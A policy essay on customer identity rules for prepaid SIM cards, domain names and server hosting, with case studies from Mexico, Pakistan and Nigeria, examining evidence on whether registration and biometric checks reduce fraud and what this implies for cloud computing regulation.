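# Identity checks on SIM cards, domain names and hosting, and what they imply for cloud computing rules

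## What an identity rule requires and how it is meant to reduce abuse

An identity rule is a law or contract that requires a provider to learn who a customer is before or while serving them. The best-known identity rules apply to banks. Governments and industry bodies have written others for mobile operators, domain name sellers and companies that rent out servers, and the most recent ones cover large-scale computing power sold over the internet. Those who write these rules mostly hope to make fraud, spam and hacking harder to commit or easier to trace. Critics answer that criminals get round the checks while everyone else faces added expense, delay and lost privacy.

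The customer in these cases buys a phone number, a domain name or a server. A phone number usually comes with a SIM card, the chip that identifies a subscriber to a mobile network. A domain name, such as example.com, is the readable address that leads to a website or mail system. A registry operates a domain ending, such as .com or .de, and sets its terms. A registrar sells names under that ending, and the registrant is the person or body that holds the name. A server is a computer that runs programs or stores data for others to reach over a network, and customers can rent all or part of one. When they rent processing, storage or networking and run software they choose on it, the product is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

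### Why offenders buy in bulk

Most people keep one phone number for years. Someone running a fraud may want hundreds of phone numbers, domain names or servers and expects to lose each one within days or hours, so the price of a replacement matters a good deal to them.

The pattern is clearest for domain names. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,474 names that criminals had registered for phishing, the use of fake sites to collect passwords and card details. Nearly half had cost $2 or less. Once a name reached a blocklist (a shared list of dangerous addresses that browsers and mail services block), a registrar or registry switched it off after 61 minutes on average, excluding names that the researchers reported themselves. Attackers therefore keep buying new names. Customers created 85 million names under generic endings such as .com and .top in 2025, and 8.5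 million of these were on blocklists by May 2026, according to Interisle Consulting Group's *Submission of Interisle research report* (2026). The firm projects that bad actors, who very rarely renew their names, bought closer to 20% of the total, because blocklists miss many names and some buyers wait months before using one.

A phone number is valuable because it can be used to open accounts on other services. Websites text a code to a new user's number to confirm that a human is signing up, and a single SIM card can receive these codes for hundreds of platforms. In October 2025 the Latvian State Police reported in *Starptautiskā operācijā "SIMcartel"* that they had seized 1,200 SIM boxes, devices that hold many cards and connect them to the network, with 40,000 cards inside. The police estimate that the service using these boxes had helped create about 50 million online accounts. That is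 more than 1,200 accounts per seized card, though the operators had presumably used up many other cards before the raid.

Rented servers attract hackers because they can be abandoned quickly. The US Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule for cloud companies, describes hackers who attack from rented American machines and then move to replacements before investigators catch up. Some hosting companies sell this ability to move quickly. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, covers "bulletproof" hosts, which knowingly rent to criminals and stonewall complaints. When defenders block such a host's network, it can obtain a new network number in two to five business days and move its addresses there.

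### Collect, verify, store, disclose

An identity rule has four steps. The provider collects the customer's details, verifies them, stores and updates them, and discloses them to whoever has a right to see them. Few rules are equally strict about all four.

Collecting identity details takes little extra work, since most online sellers already ask for an email address and a means of payment. Verification means checking that the identity is real and belongs to the person giving it, but the checks that go by that name vary widely in effort. A registrar may check only that a phone number has a plausible number of digits, send a code to see whether the phone works, or ask for a passport. Nosyk and colleagues tried opening accounts at 31 registrars. Twenty-six sent a confirmation email, six tested the phone number, and seven objected to a postal code with digits missing. None of those checks shows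 who the customer is, since even a confirmed email address proves only that somebody reads the mailbox.

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, divides an identity check into three steps: resolution (gathering enough evidence to single out one person), validation (confirming that the evidence is genuine and accurate) and verification in a narrow sense (confirming that the applicant is the person it was issued to). A stolen passport can pass validation because the document is real, but it should fail verification when the provider compares the photograph with the applicant's face.

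Storing the record keeps it available for when somebody needs it, and updating it keeps it accurate when people sell SIM cards or companies change hands. Rules differ most on disclosure. A rule may put the registrant's name and address in a public directory, reserve them for police with a court order, or let a regulator inspect the provider's procedures without seeing any customer's file. Public records let fraud victims and security researchers investigate without asking permission, but they also let stalkers look people up.

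Countries and industries have chosen quite different combinations. Some 160 governments require registration of prepaid SIM cards, according to *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs*, a policy page from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. Some also demand biometric data such as fingerprints, while the UK, the US and the Czech Republic decided against mandatory registration. The registry for Denmark's .dk ending verifies identities. ICANN, which oversees generic endings, requires registrars to collect accurate contact details but allows 15 days after the sale to check them, which is long enough to run a phishing campaign. The US cloud proposal would have required providers to collect details from every customer but verify only the foreign ones.

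### How a rule could reduce abuse

**Deterrence** works on people who would misbehave anonymously but not under their own name, and only if they believe that the record is accurate and that someone will use it. Evidence that offenders avoid leaving a trail is suggestive at best. Nosyk and colleagues found 74% fewer malicious domain names where registrars accepted bank transfers and 30% more where they accepted cryptocurrency, which fits the idea. But when they compared malicious registrations with ordinary ones, payment methods no longer distinguished the two groups.

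A rule can also raise the **cost of replacement**. Blocking an account does little harm to an offender who can open another for pennies, but it does more if each new account requires a new identity. Prices in the market for fake accounts are consistent with this. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that, in the year to July 2025, vendors charged an average of $4.93 to pass one text-message check with a Japanese number and $3.24 with an Australian one, compared with $0.26 for a US number and $0.10 for a UK one. The researchers attribute the high prices to a combination of expensive SIM cards and photo-ID rules, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the ID rules.

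For domains, Nosyk and colleagues found 70% fewer malicious names where registrars tested an email address or phone number before the purchase, and 63% fewer where the domain ending or registrar restricted who could register. These are correlations, and they probably overstate the effect. None of the model's 14 variables measures how many names a registrar sells under a given ending, so part of the gap may arise because restricted endings sell fewer names overall. Their other model avoids much of this problem by comparing malicious registrations with legitimate ones. In that model, the odds of a registration being malicious were about 19% lower where restrictions applied.

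**Attribution** means finding out after the event who was behind an account, number or domain. It depends less on what happens at sign-up than on whether the record survives and investigators have a legal way to get it. Even a false name may help them if the provider kept the payment details and IP addresses that came with it. But attribution is slow, and it leads to an arrest only where a police force can reach the suspect.

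**Linking** means recognising that several accounts belong to the same person, so that one proven complaint can get them all suspended. NIST asks providers to do this as part of identity proofing, by matching each applicant to one unique person among their users. Interisle Consulting Group tried linking as an outsider, using domain names ending in .loan. Its analysts started with 76,892 blocklisted names and looked for others that the same registrars had sold within minutes of them, on the same hosting and with the same pattern of characters, such as five-digit numbers in sequence. They found almost 32,000 more, none of which the registrars or the registry had suspended as of September 2025. Outsiders can evidently link accounts without knowing who holds them. Registrars could do it far better because they hold contact details, payment records and internet addresses, but an identity rule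 does not by itself make them do so.

### How a rule can fail

The obvious weakness of an identity rule is that customers can give a false or stolen identity. In three malicious campaigns under the .eu ending, attackers gave combinations of street and country that do not exist, and nobody stopped the registrations. Stricter checks catch invented details like these but push attackers towards using real people's documents, and Nosyk and colleagues expect more identity theft if strict checks become universal. NIST's levels of assurance offer increasing protection against both problems. The lowest aims to stop automated mass enrolment and made-up identities, the middle one adds protection against basic forgery and theft of documents, and the highest requires a face-to-face session with a trained agent and a biometric sample. Honest customers have to go through the same procedure as everyone else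 at each level.

A **stand-in registrant**, who registers a service in their own name for someone else to use, is harder to catch because every detail is true. The numbers behind the Latvian SIM boxes were registered to people from more than 80 countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Criminal SIM Card Supply Network Busted by Europol*. Some of those people may have sold the use of their names, and others may have had their identities stolen. The difference need not matter to someone who buys a finished account. *SecuritySnack*, a research note from the security company DomainTools, describes a Chinese-language shop that advertises TikTok accounts as having already passed real-name checks.

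**Resellers who do not check** their customers' identities can leave a provider with a complete file on the reseller but no information about the user, because the reseller rents capacity in its own name and sells it on. The Department of Commerce complained that foreign resellers of American cloud services might not track identity at all, which would leave investigators with no one to serve with a legal demand for the user's name. Bulletproof hosts increasingly exploit this arrangement by reselling capacity leased from legitimate companies. CISA therefore advises internet providers to vet prospective customers, for instance with proof of identity and a one-cent bank payment.

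An identity rule can also cause **displacement**, the move of abuse to another provider, country or service. When the registry for China's .cn ending tightened its requirements and raised its minimum price from around 15 cents to $10, spammers switched to other endings. An offender might also break into legitimate websites instead of registering names. FUNNULL, a criminal hosting network under US sanctions, spread its purchases over many endings and registrars, so it did not depend on any single supplier, and it kept buying after the sanctions took effect in May 2025. Displacement can still have some benefit, because moving takes effort and offenders may end up with a more cooperative provider. CISA hopes that blocking bulletproof hosts will push criminals towards legitimate ones, because those respond to complaints and police requests.

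### What a limit per person does to the price

How much an identity rule adds to an offender's costs depends heavily on how many domains each person may register, which many rules don't specify. Suppose an offender needs 100 domains at $2 each, and an identity good enough to pass the registrar's check costs $10 on the black market. The offender pays $200 for the domains plus $10 for each identity used, and needs more identities if the registrar allows fewer domains per person.

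| Domains allowed per identity | Identities needed | Cost of identities | Cost of domains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identity check | 0 | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| 100 | 1 | $10 | $200 | $210 |
| 10 | 10 | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| 1 | 100 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,200 |

The check adds 5% to the offender's bill, bringing it to $210, if one identity covers all 100 domains, but multiplies the bill by six, to $1,200, if each domain needs its own identity. If a stricter check doubles the price of an identity to $20, the first total rises by only $10, to $220, while the second rises to $2,200. A strict check without a limit on domains per person therefore mostly burdens honest customers, at least as far as replacement cost goes, though it may still help with attribution.

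Limiting how many domains one identity can buy has two problems. A web designer or a company protecting its brand has good reason to hold dozens of names. And if each registrar applies the limit separately, an offender can use one identity to buy one domain at each of 100 registrars, again paying $210. Linking domains by identity can avoid the first problem. If a registrar cancels everything under an identity once one domain proves malicious, the offender has to spread purchases over many identities or risk losing them all, while the web designer is unaffected.

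A higher price does not stop everyone either. The phishing names in the study by Nosyk and colleagues included usps.bar, which cost $69, and a buyer with a stolen credit card is not spending their own money.

### The banking model

Know your customer (KYC) is the duty, taken from banking law, to identify customers and assess the risk they pose. The international standard, set out in CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, requires banks to verify each customer's identity from reliable, independent sources and to identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a corporate customer. Mayer Brown's *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024) explains that a US bank must have a customer identification program (CIP), a written procedure for collecting, verifying and keeping customer identities. The bank takes a name, date of birth, address and identification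 number before opening an account, checks them against documents or databases, and keeps the record for five years after the account closes. The procedure must also set out when the bank will refuse or close an account. Cloud regulators borrowed this model because they too dealt with strangers opening accounts, sometimes through intermediaries. The Department of Commerce said that "temporary registration and ease of replacement" made hackers on rented servers hard to track. Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises both industries, doubted that such intricate procedures would carry over in full to cloud computing.

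## The first prepaid SIM registration laws, up to 2012

Mobile operators took contract customers' names and addresses from the start so that they could send monthly bills, and usually asked for proof that the customers could pay. Prepaid customers paid before they called, so operators ran no credit risk and had no commercial reason to ask who they were. Shops, kiosks and vending machines could sell the cards for cash. *Missed Connections*, Krishnakumar's law article on registration rules, describes the cheap "burner" phone as having no subscriber or owner information attached. Few people who bought prepaid cards were trying to hide their identity. By 2013, prepaid cards made up 77% of SIM connections worldwide and 95% in Africa, according to GSMA's *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013).

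When the Swiss parliament debated registration in March 2003, the politician Doris Leuthard said that prepaid phones figured in 60 to 70% of interception operations and in 90 to 100% of organised crime cases. Her figures show that criminals liked prepaid phones, but also that Swiss police were already tapping them without a register, since a tap requires the phone number and not the owner's name. The case for registration therefore depends on how knowing the name would help police further.

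### What a name adds to an investigation

According to GSMA's *Mandatory ‘real name’ registration by prepaid SIM card users*, officials argued that linking every connection to a named person could help police catch criminals, and that crime would therefore fall.

If a shopkeeper receives an extortion call and notes the number, the operator can tell police which other numbers that phone called and roughly where it was. But if the card is prepaid and unregistered, these records don't identify the user. A register gives detectives somebody to interview the same day. If the caller registered the card in their own name, police have a suspect. If the name belongs to a stand-in, police have found a person who may have met the offender, taken money from them or lent them a document. The record may also show which shop sold the card and when. If the same stand-in registered forty other cards, detectives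 can examine those numbers too. They can also start with a suspect and look up which numbers that person holds. An offender who wants to avoid being traced this way has to keep recruiting stand-ins, any of whom could become a witness.

That is a serious argument. It works even if criminals don't register in their own names, but only if a real stand-in registered the card and police can reach that person. A card registered with a stolen identity leads police to a victim who knows nothing, and a stolen phone can also lead them to the wrong person. If the card was bought abroad and is used on roaming, police need another country's records, which may not exist. Krishnakumar examines the value of registration data through invented investigations, including a lost phone, a bomb plot and an attack on several sites, partly because the evidence that governments offer is, in his words, "largely anecdotal".

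### At the shop counter

The GSMA dates mandatory registration from 2003, when Brazil, Germany and Switzerland introduced it, though Australia had required identity checks on prepaid customers since 2000. The *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* by Privacy International, a campaign group that opposes these laws, lists South Africa (2002), Argentina (2004), India (2005), Senegal and Mauritius (2006), Botswana, Burkina Faso and Sudan (2008), and Greece and Mexico (2009).

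Most of the early laws had similar requirements. Typically the customer showed a document, the seller copied the details onto a form, and the operator stored the record and produced it when the authorities asked. South African citizens had to give a name, address and identity number, while foreigners gave a passport number in place of the identity number. Brazilians could use an identity card, a driving licence or a taxpayer number, and the operator had to keep the details in a secure database. People who already had a SIM card had to register by a deadline. In Botswana they had until the end of 2009 to avoid disconnection, and Greece planned to block unregistered cards after July 2010.

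The weak point was the seller, who earned a commission on each SIM card and could not verify the buyer's identity document. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) explains that where a country had no identity database that operators could consult, sellers could only look at the document. Australian law enforcement agencies told their government that customers could evade such checks fairly easily because shop staff struggled to recognise invalid documents. Australia's system ran on paper and often relied on independent retailers to comply. Some criminals there reportedly bought phone shops to secure a supply of untraceable cards. China, which introduced registration in 2010, dealt with the problem by barring news-stands and convenience stores from selling SIM cards, which also left honest buyers with fewer places to buy them.

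Even an accurate form named only the person responsible for the card. In many countries the head of a household buys and activates the phones for the whole family, so a correct record could name a father when his daughter had made the call. The early laws provided for three of the four steps in an identity rule, namely collection, storage and disclosure, but largely left out verification.

### Mexico's register, 2009 to 2012

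Mexico adopted registration to stop extortion by telephone. Callers commonly claim to have kidnapped a relative and demand a ransom. According to Senator Monreal Ávila, whose figures appear in the news report *Pide senador informe sobre cifras de extorsiones telefónicas*, organised groups make the calls, generally from inside prisons. He counted 18.2 million attempted calls between 2001 and 2009, made from more than 483,000 mobile phones, or about 38 calls per phone. His figures should be treated with caution because those for losses are inconsistent. He said that 7.3 million people had each lost between 1,000 and 50,000 pesos, which implies losses of at least 7.3 billion pesos, but he put the extortionists' takings at a little over 705 million.

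Mexico's Congress created the national register of mobile phone users, known as Renaut, by a decree of 9 February 2009. The national population registry, part of the Interior Ministry, held the data, rather than the operators as was usual. According to Privacy International, new customers had to give a fingerprint when they bought a phone or contract. Existing customers, who were far more numerous, could send their details by text message.

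Mobile users in Mexico had until 10 April 2010 to register their numbers. Universidad de Guadalajara's *Difícil frenar la delincuencia con el registro de celulares*, published days after the deadline, quotes the jurist Dante Haro Reyes, who predicted that the register would not reduce extortion or kidnapping. He pointed out that users had to pay for the registration text message and that nothing prevented them from sending false data. Mony de Swaan, the head of the telecoms regulator, saw the same gap. Portal Político's *Con éxito el registro de datos de celulares* reports that he was still asking the Interior Ministry to validate the population registry numbers that users had supplied, and that he wanted the operators to build and run the database themselves.

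Not all the operators cooperated. Companies challenged the decree and the regulator's implementing rules in court, saying they violated the companies' constitutional guarantees, according to SCJN (2017), a summary from Mexico's Supreme Court. According to LatinNews' *MEXICO* (2010), Telefónica Movistar, the second-largest operator, announced two days before the deadline that it would not cut off unregistered customers, and three days after the deadline that it would seek an injunction. Reluctant customers had no reason to register except the threat of disconnection. Observatorio Nacional Ciudadano, a Mexican crime monitoring group, says that the register reached only about 20 million lines and that in 2010 the database was reported to be on sale online for 500 pesos.

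A Senate committee accepted that the case for a register seemed valid, because people committed many crimes with phones bought without any control. But it complained that the government had not explained how it would guarantee that the data were accurate and safe, according to Portal Político's *Pedirá el Senado a Blake Mora informes del Renaut*.

GSMA's 2013 paper lists six reasons that the Senate later gave for repeal:

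- Extortion calls and kidnappings had increased.
- Criminals do not register phones in their own names or those of their accomplices, and a register could lead police to accuse a victim of identity theft.
- Operators sold through thousands of agents who could not always check what customers told them.
- Registered users had no incentive to report changes, so records went out of date.
- The policy probably encouraged phone theft, fraudulent registration and the use of unregistered foreign cards.
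- Somebody might gain access to the personal data and misuse them.

Only the first of these is a crime statistic. The others are about the register's design and would matter just as much whether extortion had risen or fallen.

The Chamber of Deputies approved the repeal on 1 March 2012 (Cámara de Diputados, *Diario de los Debates*, 2012), and the federal data protection institute ordered the register's deletion the next day. In the register's place, a decree published that April required operators to help prosecutors locate a phone in real time in cases of kidnapping, extortion, threats, drug offences and organised crime (Diario Oficial de la Federación, *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones*, 2012). Prosecutors could request this with a simple official letter. The decree also required every prison to have equipment that blocked mobile signals, with a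 reach of no more than 20 metres beyond its walls.

These measures suited the crime better. A register does little to identify a prisoner whose smuggled phone is in somebody else's name, but tracing the phone to a prison helps investigators considerably, and blocking the signal prevents the call. However, live tracking authorised by a prosecutor's letter is arguably more intrusive than a name in a database, so the repeal did not clearly improve privacy. El Cronista's *Desaparecen miles de números de celular* reports that Mexico returned to compulsory identification of mobile lines in January 2026.

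### The 40% rise in extortion

Critics of registration often cite Mexico as proof that it fails. R3D's *Ficha técnica sobre la minuta sobre el Padrón Nacional de Usuarios* (2021), a briefing from a Mexican digital rights group, says without citing a source that extortion rose by 40% and kidnapping by 8% while the register operated. Both figures match the Senate's reasons for repeal, as GSMA reported them in 2013, but there the 40% refers only to the increase from 2009 to 2010 in the number of extortion calls recorded daily. GSMA does not name the body that counted the calls.

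A count of recorded calls doesn't measure the number of crimes, because it includes failed attempts and grows when more people report them. People might well report more while the government is running a national campaign about telephone extortion.

The dates also weaken the comparison. The register was already filling up in 2009, and the deadline did not pass until a hundred days into 2010. Even then, Telefónica's unregistered customers could still make calls. The comparison is therefore between a year with a partial register and a year with a somewhat fuller one, and it does not cover 2011.

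The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how many extortion calls there would have been without the register, so the 40% rise doesn't show whether it helped. Suppose calls rose from 100 a day in 2009 to 140 in 2010. If they would otherwise have reached 160, the register prevented 20 a day, or an eighth. If they would have stayed at 100, it did nothing useful and may have done harm.

Extortion in Mexico rose during a period when no register existed. Official figures reproduced by Senado de la República (2020) show 5,072 criminal cases in 2015 and 7,698 in 2019 up to November, an increase of 52%. These cases cover every kind of extortion, so they can't be compared directly with a count of phone calls, but they do show that extortion can rise steeply for reasons other than a register.

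The way officials built Renaut is better evidence against it than the crime figures are. They collected names by text message, did not validate them, and failed to prevent the database from being offered for sale. Such a register could hardly have deterred extortionists or helped detectives much. Mexico's experience is therefore strong evidence against registration without verification, but we can learn little from it about registration with verification.

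### The governments that declined

The British government considered registration after the London bombings of July 2005. It convened an expert group from the police, the intelligence agencies and the phone companies, but the group's report is confidential. Statewatch's *UK*, a news item from a civil liberties group, quotes the security minister, Lord West, who summarised the report in 2007. He said compulsory registration would bring no "significant new benefits to the investigatory process" and would make existing voluntary schemes less effective. He did not explain the second point, but presumably people who register by choice tend to give true details, and compulsion would add false ones to the same database.

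This is the most informative of the refusals, because the group included the agencies that stood to gain from a register. Without the report, though, outsiders can't check whether the group examined actual cases or relied on its members' judgement. The matter also remained unsettled within British policing. Official inspectors who later examined how police handled "county lines" gangs, which sell drugs through dedicated phone numbers, concluded that anonymous SIM cards "enable[d] criminality" and asked the Home Office to commission a review by the end of 2020.

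GSMA also names the Czech Republic, Romania and New Zealand, and in one passage Canada, as governments that considered registration and decided against it. None of them published a detailed assessment. GSMA cites reports that a key reason was the lack of evidence that registration would significantly benefit criminal investigations, but it does not separate one country's reasoning from another's. Romania's government then imposed registration by emergency ordinance in September 2019. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the ordinance down five months later, its second ruling against such a measure, which left Romania without registration.

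When a senator proposed registration in Ireland in 2017, the communications minister opposed it, arguing that easy access to a phone benefits society and that operators need no further details from prepaid customers. The three main operators already offered voluntary registration.

In 2012 the European Commission asked every member state for evidence of actual or potential benefits from registering prepaid SIM cards. Some of those states had registration laws and good reason to defend them. After reading the replies, the home affairs commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, said there was no evidence of a need for a common EU approach, in terms of benefits for either criminal investigation or the internal market. Her conclusion was about European legislation, which needs a stronger justification than a national law does. Even so, the request gave any government with persuasive results a good opportunity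 to present them.

### What "no empirical evidence" means

GSMA's 2013 paper found no empirical evidence that mandatory registration reduces crime, and none that a lack of registration raises the risk of crime or terrorism. Opponents of registration have quoted both findings ever since. GSMA's 2016 report repeated the first. Statewatch went further, saying the evidence was clear that registration "has no direct effect".

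That step is a mistake, because "no evidence" may only mean that nobody has looked, whereas a finding of "no effect" requires looking with a method capable of detecting one. GSMA refers readers to *Implications of Mandatory Registration of Mobile Phone Users in Africa*, a discussion paper by the economist Nicola Jentzsch, and to a 2006 survey of prepaid rules in developed countries. It also cites the Mexican assessment, the British expert group and the Commission's enquiry. The 2006 survey compared policies, the British and European conclusions are official judgements, and the Mexican figure is the raw trend discussed above. Krishnakumar, reviewing the field as of the end of 2018, likewise knew of no empirical evidence that registration helps prevent attacks or otherwise brings tangible benefits to police.

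Researchers could have tested the effect of registration on crime properly because countries introduced it at different times. They could have compared the change in phone-related crime in a country that had just disconnected its unregistered cards with the change over the same months in a similar country that had not. If, for example, recorded extortion rose from 50 to 60 cases per 100,000 people in the first country and from 50 to 70 in the second, registration might account for the difference of 10. The comparison would still mislead if the first government had acted because its crime was unusually high and about to fall anyway. The test would also require police to record which crimes involved a phone, in the same way before and after the law.

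The choice of outcome also matters. GSMA's main finding is about the amount of crime, while the police's best argument for registration is that it helps identify offenders. A register could leave the number of extortion calls unchanged and still help detectives solve more cases, which would show up in the share of cases solved. The British experts and the Mexican Senate both considered the effect on investigations and were unimpressed, but neither published such figures.

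GSMA has a financial interest in these laws, because its members pay to train sales staff, publicise deadlines, copy and store documents, and disconnect customers who fail to register. In Australia this cost the industry about $10 million a year. But registration also benefits operators. Nigeria, which made registration compulsory in 2011, let operators use the data for targeted marketing, and GSMA reports that customers took up many more offers as a result. Operators also need to know who their customers are before they can sell them mobile money, the payment accounts that many Africans use in place of a bank. GSMA therefore recommends voluntary registration for customers who want such services, and objects mainly to making it compulsory.

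GSMA's interest in limiting phone companies' costs is a reason to check its claim, but the claim has held up reasonably well. Security officials in London and the European Commission in Brussels did not share that interest and came to similar views. GSMA's finding does not show that registration fails, however. Krishnakumar more defensibly criticizes governments for imposing a measure with an unproven benefit and potentially severe drawbacks without first finding out whether it worked. Even so, by July 2013 at least 80 countries, 37 of them in Africa, had made registration compulsory or were actively considering it.

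## SIM registration tied to national ID and biometrics, 2013 to 2026

The early registration laws relied on shopkeepers to check identity documents, which many could not do. From 2013, a growing number of governments required operators to check customers' details against a state database instead. The operator submits the details, often with a fingerprint or facial photograph, and activates the SIM only if they match the record.

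In January 2020, 81% of countries with SIM registration laws had operators only store customers' details and share them on demand, according to Privacy International. Another 12% had operators validate the details against a government database. Biometric checks are rarer still. Privacy International counted 14 countries with them in 2021, and Comparitech's *Which governments impose SIM-card registration laws to collect data on their citizens* counts just under 20, with eight more on the way.

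Some countries also cap the number of SIMs per person, so that no one can buy them in bulk under one identity. Pakistan allows each identity card holder five SIMs for calls and three for data.

### One sale in Pakistan

The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), the country's regulator, introduced fingerprint checks for new SIMs in Karachi and Balochistan on 31 December 2013 and then extended them to the whole country, according to its notice *New SIMS are being issued through Biometric Verification System*. The reference fingerprints belong to the National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA), which issues identity cards. Under the version of the rules that Bilal (2026), in *PTA Makes It Harder to Get New SIM Cards in Pakistan*, describes, a sale goes roughly as follows:

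1. The customer takes an original identity card to a service centre, franchise or approved shop. The salesperson has a unique identification number, so the operator can later trace a bad registration to whoever handled it.
2. The customer presses a finger on a scanner, which must be able to detect artificial fingerprints.
3. The operator sends the print and the identity card number to NADRA, which compares the print with the one it holds for that number.
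4. If the two match, the operator activates the SIM and keeps a record of the sale, the check and the salesperson.

The same check applies when a customer replaces a SIM, transfers it to someone else, disowns it or moves the number to another operator. Replacement is the most sensitive of these, because a duplicate SIM takes over a number already in use.

Registering a SIM under an invented name now fails because NADRA has no record of it, and using a stolen card fails because the thief's fingerprint does not match. But a match proves only that the fingerprint is the cardholder's, not who will use the phone or whether the cardholder knew what the scan was for.

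### Re-registering 103 million SIMs

The PTA's notice also said that every older SIM was registered against an identity card, and that it was therefore wrong to say people were using illegal ones. In December 2014, gunmen massacred children at a school in Peshawar. A police official said that at least two SIMs recovered from the scene were in the names of people who had nothing to do with them. The government ordered operators to check the fingerprints of all existing prepaid customers within months.

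The results did not support the PTA's assurance. By mid-April 2015 the named holders had disowned 16.7 million of 103 million SIMs, about one in six, according to ProPakistani's *26 Million SIMs Blocked as SIM Reverification Drive Ends* (2015). Another 9.2 million remained unverified. Some people presumably gave up old cards or ones they had bought for relatives, so not every disowned card belonged to a criminal. Even so, detectives relying on a register with that many disowned entries would fairly often have gone to the wrong person.

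When the drive ended on 15 May, the PTA said it had verified nearly 75.5 million SIMs and blocked around 27.5 million, according to The Express Tribune's *PTA blocks 27.5m SIM cards as biometric verification process ends*. The April figures imply about 77 million verified cards, more than the final total. An audit might have explained the difference, but ProPakistani found that the PTA had not published one 18 months later.

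The PTA's chairman, Syed Ismail Shah, defended the exercise by calling a SIM "not a primary source of crime but a useful tool for investigation", according to Biometric Update's *Pakistan government verifies 53 million SIMs via biometric system*. This is an argument for being able to trace a SIM to its user, which depends on the record naming the right person.

### Stolen fingerprints

Farhan Chishti, a member of Pakistan's National Assembly, landed in Islamabad one afternoon in January 2026 and found that his phone was dead. Somebody in Karachi had obtained a duplicate SIM for his number, which disconnected his own SIM. Geo News' *Dead phone, drained account* (2026) reports that the person holding the duplicate enrolled Chishti in online banking, which he had never used, raised his withdrawal limit and took 1.5 million rupees.

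The shop's owner told investigators that a man had asked for the fingerprint scanner so that his mother, supposedly too weak to leave the car, could give her thumbprint. Nobody has explained how the fraudsters got Chishti's print. Investigators believe that criminals collect fingerprints in bulk from leaked data, or from businesses that take them unnecessarily, and load them into software. The PTA fined the operator 77.8 million rupees and rejected its defence that a third party had deceived the retailer. It imposed the same fine after a Karachi businessman lost 8.5 million rupees in a similar way. In that case, a bank employee had looked at the victim's account before the duplicate SIM was issued.

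These thefts point to a risk of strong verification that its supporters tend to overlook. Once banks treat control of a phone number as evidence of identity, a thief who gets past the SIM check can also get into the victim's bank accounts. Victims also can't change a stolen fingerprint as they could a password.

The problem affects far more people than a few politicians and businessmen. In September 2026 Pakistan's cybercrime agency told a parliamentary committee that it had recovered the biometric data of 600,000 citizens in a raid, according to Dunya News' *NCCIA recovers biometric data of 600,000 citizens during raid* (2026). One suspect had 195 active SIMs. The cap of eight cards per person meant that he needed at least 25 identities, which made the fraud harder but did not stop him. The PTA's chairman told the same committee that 18 million fraudulent SIMs had been blocked, though this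 total may well include the cards that people disowned in 2015.

Officials responded by looking for a second biometric. *Pakistan weighs iris biometrics for SIM registration as identity theft persists* (Macdonald, 2026) reports calls to add iris scans to SIM registration because stolen fingerprints kept undermining it. That September, NADRA also made iris scans available for children at more than 5,000 counters, according to *NADRA expands iris scan facility* (Khan, 2026). Face checks reached SIM registration sooner. The PTA proposed them in July, mainly for elderly people and labourers whose fingerprints often fail, but by September they were an anti-fraud requirement, according to *Facial Verification Now Required for SIM Cards Under PTA’s New Fraud Measures* (Daily Pakistan, 2026).

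A face or iris check should stop a criminal who has only a copied fingerprint. The PTA's chairman told the committee about a woman in Rajanpur whose case was different. Somebody asked for her thumbprint on the pretext of giving her food rations, registered a SIM in her name and used it in a terrorist attack. A face or iris check would not have helped her, because the same person could have persuaded her to look into a camera just as easily.

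### Nigeria links SIMs to national ID numbers

Nigeria had required fingerprints for SIM registration since 2011, but operators left many badly registered SIMs active. In October 2015 the Nigerian Communications Commission fined MTN, the largest operator, 1.04 trillion naira (then about $5.2 billion), or 200,000 naira for each of 5.2 million SIMs it had failed to disconnect. MTN settled in June 2016 for 330 billion naira, just under a third of the original fine. Even the reduced fine gave operators a strong reason to disconnect any customer whose registration was in doubt.

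In December 2020 the government told customers to link every SIM to a national identification number (NIN). From 4 April 2022 it barred outgoing calls on about 73 million unlinked lines. Some people had not linked their lines because of privacy worries, while others had no NIN or could not easily reach a registration centre, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. The regulator announced that the programme was complete by September 2024, according to the newspaper Leadership.

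Nigeria's government presented the link as a way to fight kidnappers, who negotiate ransoms by phone. Isa Pantami, the communications minister who championed it, said the policy had significantly reduced kidnapping and banditry, according to Arise News' *Nigeria*. Later kidnappings make a lasting drop hard to believe. In November 2025 attackers abducted more than 300 students and staff from a school in Niger State, and others took 25 schoolgirls in Kebbi, according to PRNigeria's *Rising Insecurity Raises Questions Over Effectiveness of Nigeria’s NIN-SIM Policy*.

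Tuki (2026), in *A nation on the edge*, analyses a 2024 national survey in which nearly one in three Nigerians said they knew somebody who had been kidnapped in the past five years. The figure shows how common the crime is, but not whether the policy worked, because the five years include the time before SIMs were linked to national IDs, the long rollout and the period after unlinked SIMs were barred.

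Better evidence is that the police seem to have made very little use of the data. One person quoted in Biometric Update's *Nigeria struggles to utilize biometric SIM registration to ID criminals* knew of only three kidnapping investigations that had used it successfully. Pantami, by then out of office, told critics that if the security agencies were not using the data, he was "more frustrated than any person", according to Peoples Gazette. A register that detectives rarely consult does little to deter kidnappers, so Nigeria's experience is stronger evidence about its police than about biometric verification.

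### Still no comparison group

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing crime under biometric registration with crime in a similar place without it, and GSMA has not changed its view of the evidence. The nearest thing to a favourable result comes from operators in Nigeria and Tanzania. Biometric Update's *Identity in reverse* reports that they told a conference fraud rates had fallen, for example in mobile money, but it does not give the rates. Operators are well placed to notice fraud on their own networks, though they had also just spent heavily on the new checks.

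In Pakistan, fingerprint checks reached Karachi and Balochistan first. Researchers could have tested the effect of the checks by comparing the change in telephone extortion there in early 2014 with the change in Lahore, but apparently none did. Karachi was in the middle of a large security operation, and older SIMs with doubtful records remained in use everywhere, so the comparison would have been flawed. It would still have been more informative than national crime totals.

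### What a match does not prevent

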